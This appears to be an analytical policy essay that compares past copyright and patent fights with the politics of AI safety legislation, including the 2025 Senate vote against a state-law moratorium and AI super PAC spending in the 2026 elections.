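Less than three months after those works entered the public domain, opponents of a new EU copyright directive lost despite having many of the advantages of 2012. The clause they objected to, first numbered Article 13 and later Article 17, makes large sites such as YouTube liable for what their users upload unless the sites make their best efforts to get a licence and to keep out works that copyright owners have identified. Opponents argued that this would force sites to install automatic filters, which cannot reliably tell a parody from a pirated copy.

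Google opposed the clause, and more than five million people signed a petition against it. The German Wikipedia shut down for a day on March 21, 2019, and tens of thousands of people demonstrated that weekend. The European Parliament still passed the directive on March 26, by 348 votes to 274, with 36 abstentions.

Several things had changed since ACTA. Supporters could now point to victims on their side, the musicians and journalists who said that platforms earned money from their work and paid them too little. Film studios had looked like the powerful side in 2012, but by 2019 Google did, and many European politicians resented American technology companies. Supporters could therefore present a vote for stricter copyright as a vote against a monopoly. The Commission published an article, which it soon withdrew, describing the opponents as a "mob" that had been told to save a dragon.

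The directive also included concessions to some likely opponents. It exempted non-profit encyclopedias and open-source software sites from the clause and gave small new platforms lighter duties. Wikipedia's German editors protested anyway, but the exemption left the programmers who had fought software patents in 2005 with less at stake. Newspaper publishers gained a new right to payment when online services reused their articles, so they had a reason to lobby for the whole directive.

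Finally, opponents could not get a separate vote on the clause. A motion to allow votes on amendments failed by 317 to 312, so members had to accept or reject the whole directive, which also contained popular measures, including exceptions for research and teaching. Several members said afterwards that they had pressed the wrong button on the motion. Their corrections would have reversed the result if corrections counted, but opponents would still have needed a majority to delete the clause.

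The directive's opponents had won an earlier vote in July 2018, when Parliament refused by 318 to 278 to open negotiations on its committee's text. Unlike the votes that had killed the measures on software patents and ACTA, this one only sent the text back for amendment. That gave the directive's supporters time to offer concessions and find new votes, and Parliament approved a revised version two months later.

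### The conditions for a diffuse win

The six conditions below recur in these cases. The last row is the defeat.

| Case | Organised industry on the public's side | High salience | Identifiable victim | Single yes-or-no vote | Blocking, not enacting | Lasting organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doha Declaration, 2001 | Yes: generic drug makers | Yes | Yes: AIDS patients | No: negotiated by consensus | No | Yes |
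| Software patents, 2005 | Partly: small and open-source firms | Partly: mostly programmers | Partly: small developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SOPA and PIPA, 2012 | Yes: internet companies | Yes | Partly: website users | Planned, never held | Yes | Yes |
| ACTA, 2012 | Weak | Yes | Partly: internet users | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US copyright expiry, 2019 | Possible, never tested | Low, but easy to raise | No | None needed | Yes | Yes |
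| EU copyright directive, 2019 (lost) | Yes: internet companies | Yes | Disputed: users or artists | Yes, but on a mixed package | Yes | Yes |

Six cases are too few to measure how much each condition matters, especially since the list was drawn up after the results were known. A few votes might also have changed the 2019 defeat.

The public side was usually trying to stop a proposal. A bill must pass several stages, and its opponents need to stop it at only one. If there were four stages and opponents had only a 30% chance of stopping the bill at each, they would win about three times in four (1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%). Benkler and colleagues described SOPA as a favourable case for online protest because Congress offers so many chances to block a bill.

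Public attention, an industry ally and large protests are not enough to win. The opponents of the 2019 directive had the first two and lost. According to Kapczynski, more than 500,000 farmers gathered in Bangalore in 1993 to demand that India reject TRIPS, and India joined anyway. Like the 2019 directive, TRIPS came in a package with other things that decision-makers wanted. An industry that expects a public fight therefore has good reason to put its demand in a larger bill and to find sympathetic beneficiaries for it.

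Lasting organisations existed in every case, including the defeat, so their presence cannot explain why the public side won or lost. They may still be necessary, because somebody has to read the drafts before the public is interested. The EFF and Public Knowledge did this for the American bills in 2010 and 2011. Such groups can also keep working after a protest ends, when the other side starts looking for another way to get what it wants.

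Supporters of AI safety law have a harder task than SOPA's opponents had, because they have to pass laws as well as stop bad ones. Their position improves once a law exists, because they can block a later bill to repeal or preempt it. But the amendments that weakened California's and New York's bills had no separate public vote, and each was part of a package that supporters still wanted to pass.

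### How the medicines victory was narrowed

The Doha Declaration left one problem unsolved. TRIPS required a country that issued a compulsory licence to use it mainly to supply its own market. India and Brazil could work within this rule because they had factories. But a country without a drug industry had to import generics, and the country producing them might not be allowed to make them for export.

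Trade officials agreed on a temporary solution in 2003, and in 2005 members of the World Trade Organization approved it as the first amendment to one of the organisation's core agreements. Kapczynski judged that it gave developing countries only "marginally more flexibility". A country that wants to import a drug must usually tell the organisation which drug it needs and how much. The exporting country then issues a licence for that quantity alone, and the manufacturer must make its pills or packaging distinguishable from the original. Few companies will go through this for one small order. Rwanda completed the process, receiving AIDS drugs from the Canadian company Apotex in 2008 and 2009, but no other country did so in the following decade.

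Meanwhile, the United States sought stricter rules in separate trade deals, completing agreements with more than a dozen countries from 2000 to 2007. These typically limited the grounds for compulsory licences, extended patents to make up for delays in drug approval, and gave companies exclusive rights over the test data they submitted to regulators.

The data rule can make a compulsory licence useless, even though the rule doesn't refer to such licences. Suppose a country licenses a local company to copy a patented cancer drug. The company needs the health regulator's approval, which generic makers normally get by relying on the original company's trials. If the trade deal forbids relying on those trials for five years, the local company must repeat them or wait, unless the country's law makes an exception. The country keeps its right under the Doha Declaration to override the patent, but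 patients cannot buy the cheaper drug in the meantime.

Campaigners won a partial reversal in 2007, when Democrats in Congress and the Bush administration agreed to soften these terms in several pending deals. The dispute resumed in October 2020, when India and South Africa proposed suspending patents and other intellectual property rights on Covid-19 vaccines, treatments and tests for the duration of the pandemic. Members did not agree until June 2022, after the worst shortages had passed, and they approved only a limited relaxation of the rules on vaccine patents.

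The exemption for the poorest countries has lasted better. In 2015 members extended its expiry from 2016 to 2033. Until then, these countries can leave patents on medicines unenforced without having to issue a licence, notify anyone or defend a decision against a drug company.

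## Who opposes the AI industry and what they have won

In June 2025, musicians, bereaved parents, dockworkers and Republican governors joined AI safety groups in opposing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium. Most of these opponents were not thinking about frontier models. They also wanted different things, so the industry may be able to satisfy some and isolate the rest.

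### The 99–1 vote

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas championed the moratorium as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. By the time the moratorium reached the Senate floor, it had been changed from an outright ban on state laws to a condition on funding. States that regulated AI would have been unable to draw on a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Divided equally, the fund came to $10 million a state, which a rich state could have given up to keep its laws. Opponents still feared that companies would use the text to challenge state laws in court.

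Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, was worried about her state's musicians. Governor Bill Lee had signed Tennessee's ELVIS Act in March 2024. It makes people liable for using AI to imitate someone's voice or likeness without permission (Privacy Daily, *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law*, 2025). The act protects a singer's voice, which copyright does not, and the music business depends on both kinds of right. Cruz insisted that the moratorium would not affect the act.

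Blackburn's position shifted as the vote approached:

- She proposed a two-year moratorium that would exempt existing state AI laws, including the ELVIS Act, according to Axios (2025).
- On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on five years, with exemptions for laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, images and likenesses.
- On the night of June 30 she abandoned that deal, and she then led an amendment with the Democrat Maria Cantwell to delete the moratorium.

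The deal collapsed over a condition on the exemptions. States would have had to show that an exempted law did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, as Axios (2025) reported. But a law against voice cloning works by burdening AI systems. A company that sells cloning software might have to screen recordings and turn away customers who want to imitate a famous singer. The company could then have argued in court that the burden was disproportionate and the exemption did not apply.

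More than 130 organisations made this objection in a joint statement, which appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that even the ELVIS Act was at risk. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, complained that the senators had not consulted it.

Cruz had in effect offered musicians and child-safety groups an exemption in return for dropping their opposition, as copyright owners had done with restaurants in 1998. Any restaurant owner could check whether the 1998 exemption applied by measuring floor space and counting loudspeakers, whereas the musicians' exemption depended on how judges would read the word "disproportionate".

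State officials also lobbied hard against the moratorium. *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (Blackburn, 2025) reports that 37 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had spoken out before the vote. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led the governors' letter, according to PBS. Parents whose children had died after online harms also appealed to senators. One of them, Megan Garcia of Florida, said the moratorium would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity".

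The vote came on July 1, during 27 hours of rapid voting on amendments. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the moratorium. MeriTalk noted that Cruz himself voted to delete it.

Fewer senators wanted states to regulate AI than the margin suggests. Republicans held 53 seats, so the moratorium would fail if four of them sided with the Democrats. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, that became likely, and other Republicans had little reason to vote for an unpopular measure that would fail anyway.

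Opponents of the moratorium also benefited from getting a separate vote on it. Republicans could delete it without giving up the rest of Trump's bill, which the Senate passed 51 to 50 that day, according to Inside Privacy. Opponents of Europe's 2019 copyright directive had fallen five votes short of getting a separate vote, and the directive passed.

Catastrophic risk played little part in the debate over the AI moratorium. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell defended state laws on robocalls, faked images and self-driving cars. No state had yet enacted a frontier safety law, so the supporters of California's SB 53 were free to act partly because people with other concerns had opposed the moratorium.

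Blackburn was open to preemption in principle. She wanted Congress to pass its own laws on children's safety, privacy and digital copies of people first, and expected those federal laws to override state laws.

### What each group wants

| Group | Main aim | What might satisfy it without a frontier safety law |
|---|---|---|
| State officials | Keep the power to pass and enforce their own laws | Preemption that spares general consumer law |
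| Child-safety groups | Safer products for minors, and the right to sue | An exemption for child-protection laws |
| Unions | Limits on automation | Job protections |
| Musicians and other rights holders | Control over copies of their work, voices and faces | A federal law on digital likenesses |
| AI safety organisations | Testing, disclosure and outside checks for the most capable models | Very little |
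| Residents opposed to data centres | No new data centres near them | A local ban |

State officials can often act without new AI laws. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors (Hashim and Irwin 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Attorneys general who can bring such cases may not fight hard for a law on safety frameworks.

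Unions have even less reason to push for frontier safety laws. The International Longshore and Warehouse Union, which represents more than 40,000 workers, opposed the moratorium on state AI laws because states might want to protect workers from automation. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois don't offer that protection, and a model that passes Illinois's audits could still replace dockworkers.

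Some members of the 2025 alliance had opposed each other in earlier fights over copyright. The Writers Guild of America East, whose members write for film and television, urged people to phone their senators to oppose the moratorium. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had helped defeat SOPA, also opposed it. Both groups wanted states to be free to regulate AI, but they could easily disagree about a law that banned imitating an actor in a parody.

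Data centres divide the opponents of the AI industry most sharply. Residents who object to a data centre's noise or water use don't want it built near them. Anthropic, which pays for much of the campaign for AI safety rules, has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power and needs new data centres to supply it. Some safety advocates might welcome a ban on building them because it would slow AI development, but Anthropic, their largest corporate donor, would lose money.

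These differences make the alliance easy to split. The FRONTIER Act would leave general state laws and protections for minors in place, so attorneys general and child-safety groups would lose little under it. AI safety organisations might therefore have to oppose it without them.

### Two networks of AI money

The AI industry is divided over regulation. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, wants light regulation and one national standard. It began in August 2025 with around $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The network supports Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

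Its main rival is Public First, which wants stronger safeguards and also has one super PAC for each party. A related nonprofit, Public First Action, does not have to name its donors. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the nonprofit had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported that one of the first politicians the nonprofit backed was Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee.

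Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its July announcement that neither gift could be spent on influencing elections. But a gift that pays for public education frees other donors' money for campaigns, which weakens the restriction. In the spring quarter alone, Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to its super PAC for Democrats, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to a Public First super PAC, which can spend it on elections.

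When Anthropic (2026) announced the first gift, it denied that the policies it supported were for its own benefit, arguing that good rules mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It also said that transparency rules should exempt developers of less powerful models. By July, in addition to transparency, it wanted outside evaluation of dangerous models, fines, and a way for governments to slow or block a release.

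Anthropic nevertheless has a commercial interest in much of this. New rules would cost more for rivals that are less careful than Anthropic. Customers who worry about safety may prefer a company known for supporting regulation. Anthropic also wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and on copying the abilities of American models, and both would hold back its Chinese competitors. Its support for a government power to block releases is harder to explain by self-interest, because governments could use that power against Anthropic too.

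Molly White, a researcher who tracks technology companies' political spending, said the fight between the networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic" (WYSU, 2026). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats both camps as part of one effort to buy influence. It found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms. On this view, the public should not rely on one rich company to protect it from another. The criticism is fair, since Anthropic could withdraw its support as soon as Congress offered terms that suited it. But without that support, advocates of safety laws would have had far less to spend.

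### The Bores primary

The two networks' most expensive contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat, where Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Outside groups spent more than $40 million on the race, making it the year's most expensive House primary.

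Bores came second. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Micah Lasher won with 39% of the vote and had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two big AI companies that he would not be taking his cues "from either of you".

Leading the Future gained little in policy, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that the attacks had backfired. He said Bores had been polling in single digits before they began, and the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin probably gives the backlash too much credit, since Bores also had millions of dollars of favourable advertising.

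The campaign may have been aimed at other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that super PACs spend partly to send them a signal. A legislator elsewhere might now hesitate to sponsor an AI bill, even if voters would like it. But Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose AI transparency bill the White House had opposed, criticised AI super PACs throughout his campaign for the state senate and won his race the same day that Bores lost.

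### Spending and results in November

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to White's tracker. News reports often added the cryptocurrency industry's spending to this and reported a total of $250 million. White (2026) showed in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that about $170 million of that total was crypto money, including the $64 million spent on the Ohio Senate race.

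The side that wanted more regulation spent at least as much on candidates as its opponents. By late June, groups favouring safety rules had spent nearly $28 million and groups favouring lighter regulation $22 million, Rogelberg reported. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) put spending by the lighter-regulation groups at more than $29 million by the end of October. Olson's theory would not predict such a close contest between an industry and the public, but much of the safety side's money came from one company, its staff and a few other rich donors rather than from the public.

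Both networks spent mainly on the primaries. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), they spent $50.7 million there, including $21.3 million on Bores, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. The following results, drawn from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (Sataua and White, 2026), are for competitive races where AI groups spent money, and the sums exclude crypto money.

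| Race | AI group and amount | Its side | Result for its side |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's allies: $4.8 million | Darline Graham (Republican) | Lost |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future: $590,000 | Aaron Flint (Republican) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future: $509,000, in the primary | Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 | Against Buckhout | Won |
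| Florida 25th | Leading the Future: $260,000 | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Won |
| Florida 25th | Public First: $857,000 | Scott Singer (Republican) | Lost |
| Colorado 8th | Public First: $600,000 | Against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $274,000 | Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Won |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First: $960,000, in the primary | Rhett Marques (Republican) | Lost |
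| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $1 million | Mike Rogers (Republican) | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 | Susan Collins (Republican) | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 | Ashley Hinson (Republican) | Lost |

The Guardrails Alliance is a super PAC backed by technology workers who want stricter rules. White describes the Alliance for a Better Future as a conservative AI group. In the table, Leading the Future's side won one of its four races, and Public First's side won two of its four.

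### A national swing or a backlash against AI?

The candidates' party explains these results much better than AI policy does. AI groups backed nine Republicans in the table, and eight of them lost. In all three races where an AI group backed a Democrat or attacked a Republican, the Democrat won. Republicans lost whether their AI money came from opponents or supporters of regulation, as one would expect in a year when Democrats gained ground nearly everywhere and won both chambers of Congress.

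AI may have contributed to that swing. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Campaigns usually test a message before paying to broadcast it, so Democratic strategists evidently thought this one would help. But Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies, and many of the advertisements it counted were about living costs or billionaires' influence. The candidates may also have misjudged what would win votes.

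In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews nicknamed her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline" and beat her by 4.4 percentage points. Graham had received more money from the AI industry than any other candidate in a competitive general election race. That support may have lost her votes, but we can't tell from one race in a Democratic year.

Local ballot measures are better evidence, because people voted on data centres directly. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 such measures on the same day, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). These places were probably not typical, since people are more likely to demand a vote where a data centre is already unpopular. Still, a swing between parties can't easily explain such a lopsided result.

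Smith wrote that AI was rarely the main issue of the campaign, but investors seem to have thought the outcome would affect the industry. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election.

Leading the Future has preferred to stress the candidates it helped elect. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates it had backed in primaries had won, according to a CNBC article republished by Rep. Lieu's office. After Bores lost, the group's co-founder Josh Vlasto said it would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", ignoring the defeats of Republicans it had backed.

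Some of the industry's leaders were less satisfied than Vlasto. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported that Brockman had told staff he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million, calling the subject "so much of a distraction". The network finished the elections with just over $20 million unspent.

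The industry may have lost less influence in Congress than the results of competitive races suggest. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. That money could hardly have changed who won, but it may make the winners more willing to listen to the industry when drafting an AI bill. Members from safe seats also tend to stay in Congress longest.

### Agreement and salience

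Most Americans tell pollsters they are uneasy about AI. Rouhandeh reports that in a CNN poll of September 2026, more than 75% had fears or concerns about AI's growth, and seven in ten opposed building data centres in their communities. An NBC News poll in March found that 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. When Anthropic announced its first gift, it cited a poll in which 69% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

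These polls measure agreement, but a politician considering weakening a safety law also needs to know how many people would change their vote because of it. Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues. Rogelberg reported that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th.

The electoral risk of weakening AI rules depends on how many voters would switch candidates over the issue, as well as how many want stricter rules. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a district, and 75% of them want stricter rules. If 1% of that group would switch from a candidate who had weakened the rules to the opponent, 2,250 votes would move and the margin would change by 1.5 percentage points. If 5% would switch, the margin would change by 7.5 points, more than enough to have decided the South Carolina race.

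AI super PACs have mostly tried to keep AI out of their advertising. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 of their online video campaigns and found that they promoted candidates on partisan themes. One praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", and another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". The quiet politics Culpepper described suits companies that want lighter rules. Anthropic, by contrast, said it had made its second gift partly to draw more public attention to AI policy.

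Voters also notice some AI issues more than others. A data centre is visible from the road, and parents can easily imagine a chatbot harming their child. Few people have an opinion about whether a developer should report stolen model weights before or after someone is hurt. Even if AI rises to the top of Blue Rose's list, voters may judge politicians on data centres and ignore the reporting rule.

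### AI and the conditions for a diffuse win

The six conditions from the copyright and patent victories fit the 2025 vote better than they fit frontier safety law today.

| Condition | Moratorium vote, July 2025 | Frontier safety law, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organised industry on the public's side | Yes: music | Partly: Anthropic and auditors |
| High salience | Partly: mostly state officials and organised groups | High for data centres and children, low for audits and reporting |
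| Identifiable victim | Yes: children and singers | No |
| Single yes-or-no vote | Yes, on the amendment | Unlikely |
| Blocking, not enacting | Yes | Yes against preemption, no for new duties |
| Lasting organisations | Yes | Yes, and better funded than in 2025 |

Supporters of frontier audits cannot yet point to anyone whom an audit would have saved, which is a serious weakness. Parents who lobbied the Senate in 2025 could talk about children they had lost, and Tennessee's singers could explain what they would lose if someone copied their voices.

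Anthropic is also a less dependable ally than the music business was. Tennessee's musicians already had a state law that the moratorium threatened. Anthropic says it opposes preemption only until Congress enacts stronger safeguards, so it might support a federal bill that other safety groups considered too weak.

Democratic control of Congress should make it easier for supporters of state laws to stop a preemption bill. But they may not get another vote as simple as the one in 2025, when Republicans could remove the moratorium without losing their tax cuts. A bill that combines preemption with federal audits would force members who like the audits to accept preemption too, unless they could vote on each separately. In the House, the majority's leaders usually decide which amendments reach the floor, and from January those leaders will be Democrats.

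## How far intellectual property history can predict AI safety law

Copyright and patent history can help forecast AI safety law only if safety law resembles intellectual property law in the ways that decided the earlier fights. The two differ in that safety law places duties on companies instead of giving them rights, an AI accident could be sudden and deadly, governments treat AI as a security matter, and some large developers may want rules that hurt their rivals.

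### Companies that want relief

In Wilson's grid, the 1998 copyright extension was client politics, with benefits going to copyright owners and costs spread across the public. A new safety law instead puts its costs on a few developers and needs a champion to pass. Copyright owners had to persuade Congress to act, whereas AI developers often need only persuade a legislature to do nothing or to remove a clause. Safety bills are therefore more likely to be weakened before they pass than the 1998 case would suggest.

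However, many companies in copyright history also wanted relief from a duty. Jukebox operators, cable companies, restaurants and internet platforms owed copyright owners money or faced lawsuits from them, and all of them won exemptions or cheap licences. They resemble AI developers more closely than Disney or the songwriters do. But they had to bargain with copyright owners, who fought back. AI developers may get relief more easily, because they owe their duties to the public, which has no trade association.

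### Accidents and the example of car safety

A visible disaster can change the politics of an industry quickly. In the 1960s the drug thalidomide, which companies had sold without adequate testing, caused thousands of birth defects and deaths. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), call the tragedy a watershed for drug regulation.

American carmakers were as concentrated an interest as any film studio, and they lost too. By the mid-1960s crashes were killing nearly 50,000 Americans a year, and the industry mostly blamed drivers. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer Ralph Nader argued that the cars were dangerous by design. General Motors hired detectives to investigate his private life, and in March 1966 its president had to apologise to a Senate subcommittee. That year the Senate voted 76 to 0, and the House 371 to 0, to let the federal government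 set safety standards for all new cars.

The carmakers did better on the details of the law. Congress left out the criminal penalties that Nader wanted and capped fines at $400,000 for any related series of violations. General Motors' revenue that year was about $20 billion, so the cap equalled roughly ten and a half minutes of it. Regulators first proposed requiring airbags or something similar in 1969, but airbags became compulsory in all new cars only in the late 1990s, after years of lawsuits, lobbying and reversals.

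A serious AI accident would therefore make new duties more likely and repeal harder, but it might not protect the fines or the start dates. AI's critics also can't point to a large number of past deaths and a product to blame for them, as Nader could in 1965. If criminals used a model to attack a hospital, investigators might never find out which model it was. The developer could blame the criminals, much as carmakers had blamed drivers.

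### National security

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) report in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* that AI companies regularly tell US policymakers that regulation would help China win an "AI arms race". Birhane and colleagues found that appeals to the national interest were among the three most common justifications in news reports for treating the industry leniently. This should weaken the forecast for duties to publish information, because foreign rivals can also read anything made public.

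The companies behind TRIPS also appealed to the national interest. But some officials fear what AI models can do, and they had no such fear of patented drugs. Security agencies have their own reasons to want prompt reports of model theft, even when nobody has been hurt. The federal FRONTIER Act would require such reports and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model. Security concerns may therefore weaken public disclosure while strengthening confidential reporting and government control.

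### When large companies want the rules

The economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, while bootleggers profited from the bans because their legal competitors had to close. The R Street Institute, a think tank that prefers private governance of AI to public regulation, applies this "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI. It argues that safety advocates make the moral case for rules, and that large developers support the same rules because compliance costs burden small firms most.

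If the theory explained most of AI policy, large developers would be asking for strict duties on everyone. But the California and New York laws exempt smaller developers from most duties. Only three of the 17 experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. One thought the idea made no sense because training a model could cost a billion dollars, which already keeps small firms out. Another thought developers weren't trying to shut out rivals, because their products weren't yet commercially successful. That reason no longer applies, since OpenAI now earns $10 billion in a quarter.

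A former congressional staffer suggested to Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that their rivals have to pay for it too. Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits this motive, which would make published safety frameworks more durable than the copyright cases alone suggest. The motive doesn't extend to duties beyond the leading companies' current practice.

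R Street would rely on insurers and voluntary standards bodies, which would lose business if their assurances proved worthless. That could work well for product quality, because dissatisfied customers can buy from someone else. It is less convincing for catastrophic risk, because most of the people harmed by an accident would not be the developer's customers.

### How often money wins

Between 1999 and 2002, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues tried to measure how often lobbying works without starting from famous cases. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), they drew organisations at random from federal lobbying reports, giving more active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue he or she had worked on. The issues ranged from trade with China to Medicaid payments for social workers who treat nursing-home patients. The team interviewed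 more than 300 lobbyists and officials about 98 issues, identified the sides on each and followed the issues for four years.

They then checked how often the side with more of a given resource got the outcome it wanted.

| Resource | How often the side with more of it won | Issues compared |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign contributions | 47% | 64 |
| Spending on lobbying | 52% | 64 |
| Former officials working as lobbyists | 55% | 40 |
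| Members | 53% | 64 |
| Allies at the top of government | 45% | 31 |

None of these figures differs reliably from 50%. Two reasons are that a rich group's campaign tends to attract rich opponents, and that rich and poor groups often work on the same side. One of the 98 issues was a plan to let manufacturers make generic AIDS drugs for Africa without paying the patent owners. The drug industry's trade association was one of the best-funded lobbies in the study, while ACT UP, an AIDS protest group on the other side, had no lobbyists. But ACT UP had many allies, and when Baumgartner and colleagues added up each side's resources, the gap was far smaller.

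Defending existing policy was a much bigger advantage than having money. After four years, nothing had changed on about six issues in ten. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes a campaign to abolish a 3% tax on phone bills that dated from the Spanish-American War. Nearly 100 groups supported the campaign, nobody organised against it, and only two House members voted no. But the Senate had other priorities, and by the next Congress the budget surplus was gone, which ended the chance of a tax cut.

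The two sides had very unequal resources on only 19 issues. The much richer side won six times out of seven when it was defending existing policy and five times out of twelve when it was seeking change. Baumgartner and colleagues take this as evidence that the much richer side tends to win, but five out of twelve is about the same as the rate of change across all 98 issues. With so few cases, the safest reading is that money may help to block a change but hasn't been shown to do much to bring one about.

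For AI, this suggests a state safety law should be hard to displace once passed, even if very rich companies oppose it. But the study covered federal policy, which moves slowly, whereas three states passed frontier AI laws within about ten months. It also scored each side as getting all, some or none of what it wanted. If developers failed to stop a bill but persuaded legislators to cut its fines by 90%, the score would hardly reflect the cut's value to them. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that existing policy may already favour whoever won the previous dispute.

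### Whose opinions count

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page were gloomier in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), concluding that average citizens had "little or no independent influence" on US policy. They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes, asked between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether each change happened within four years. They compared the views of people with middle incomes, people richer than 90% of the population, and organised interest groups. On their own, the middle group's views predicted policy fairly well, with a coefficient of 0.64. When Gilens and Page put all three groups in one statistical model, that coefficient fell to 0.03, while the coefficient was 0.76 for the rich and 0.56 for interest groups.

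Bashir (2015) showed that Gilens and Page's method could easily have missed real influence. Middle-income and rich Americans mostly want the same policies, so it is hard to tell statistically which group politicians are following. He generated artificial data in which the middle group's true influence was about 0.4, more than half that of the rich, and the method still put it near zero in more than 20% of trials. He also found that the middle group got its way on 47% of the 185 questions on which the two groups disagreed. Bashir accepted that business and the wealthy have advantages, but argued that Gilens and Page had not shown that average citizens have almost no influence.

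The data also suggest that popular support is weak protection for a bill. Even when at least 80% of middle-income Americans wanted a change, it happened slightly less than half the time, and only a little more often when at least 80% of the rich wanted it. The 84% support that pollsters found for New York's RAISE Act therefore did not guarantee that the act would become law, let alone that its reporting rule would survive.

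Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) tried to reconcile the two studies. It proposed that a small top tier of lobbies shapes policy, as Gilens had found, while the total money on each side cancels out. But Baumgartner and colleagues had found that a side was no more likely to win when it had more of *Fortune* magazine's 25 most powerful lobbies, and Gilens and Page had built their list of interest groups largely from the same rankings. The disagreement therefore remains open, and neither study supports a confident forecast that the richer side will win.

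### Counting the AI industry's influence

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 about how AI companies try to influence US policy. The interviewees included congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers, but nobody then working for a company that developed general-purpose models. In 15 interviews, experts said that companies influenced which problems policymakers discussed. Direct lobbying came up in 13 interviews and influence through universities in 10. Most interviewees feared that this influence would lead to weak rules or none, though most did not think the industry had already captured US policy.

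Birhane and colleagues defined 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture, from lobbying to exaggerating what a technology can do, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Two researchers read each article separately. Before they discussed their answers, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and entirely different ones for 35. They settled most disagreements afterwards, but another pair might well have reached a different total.

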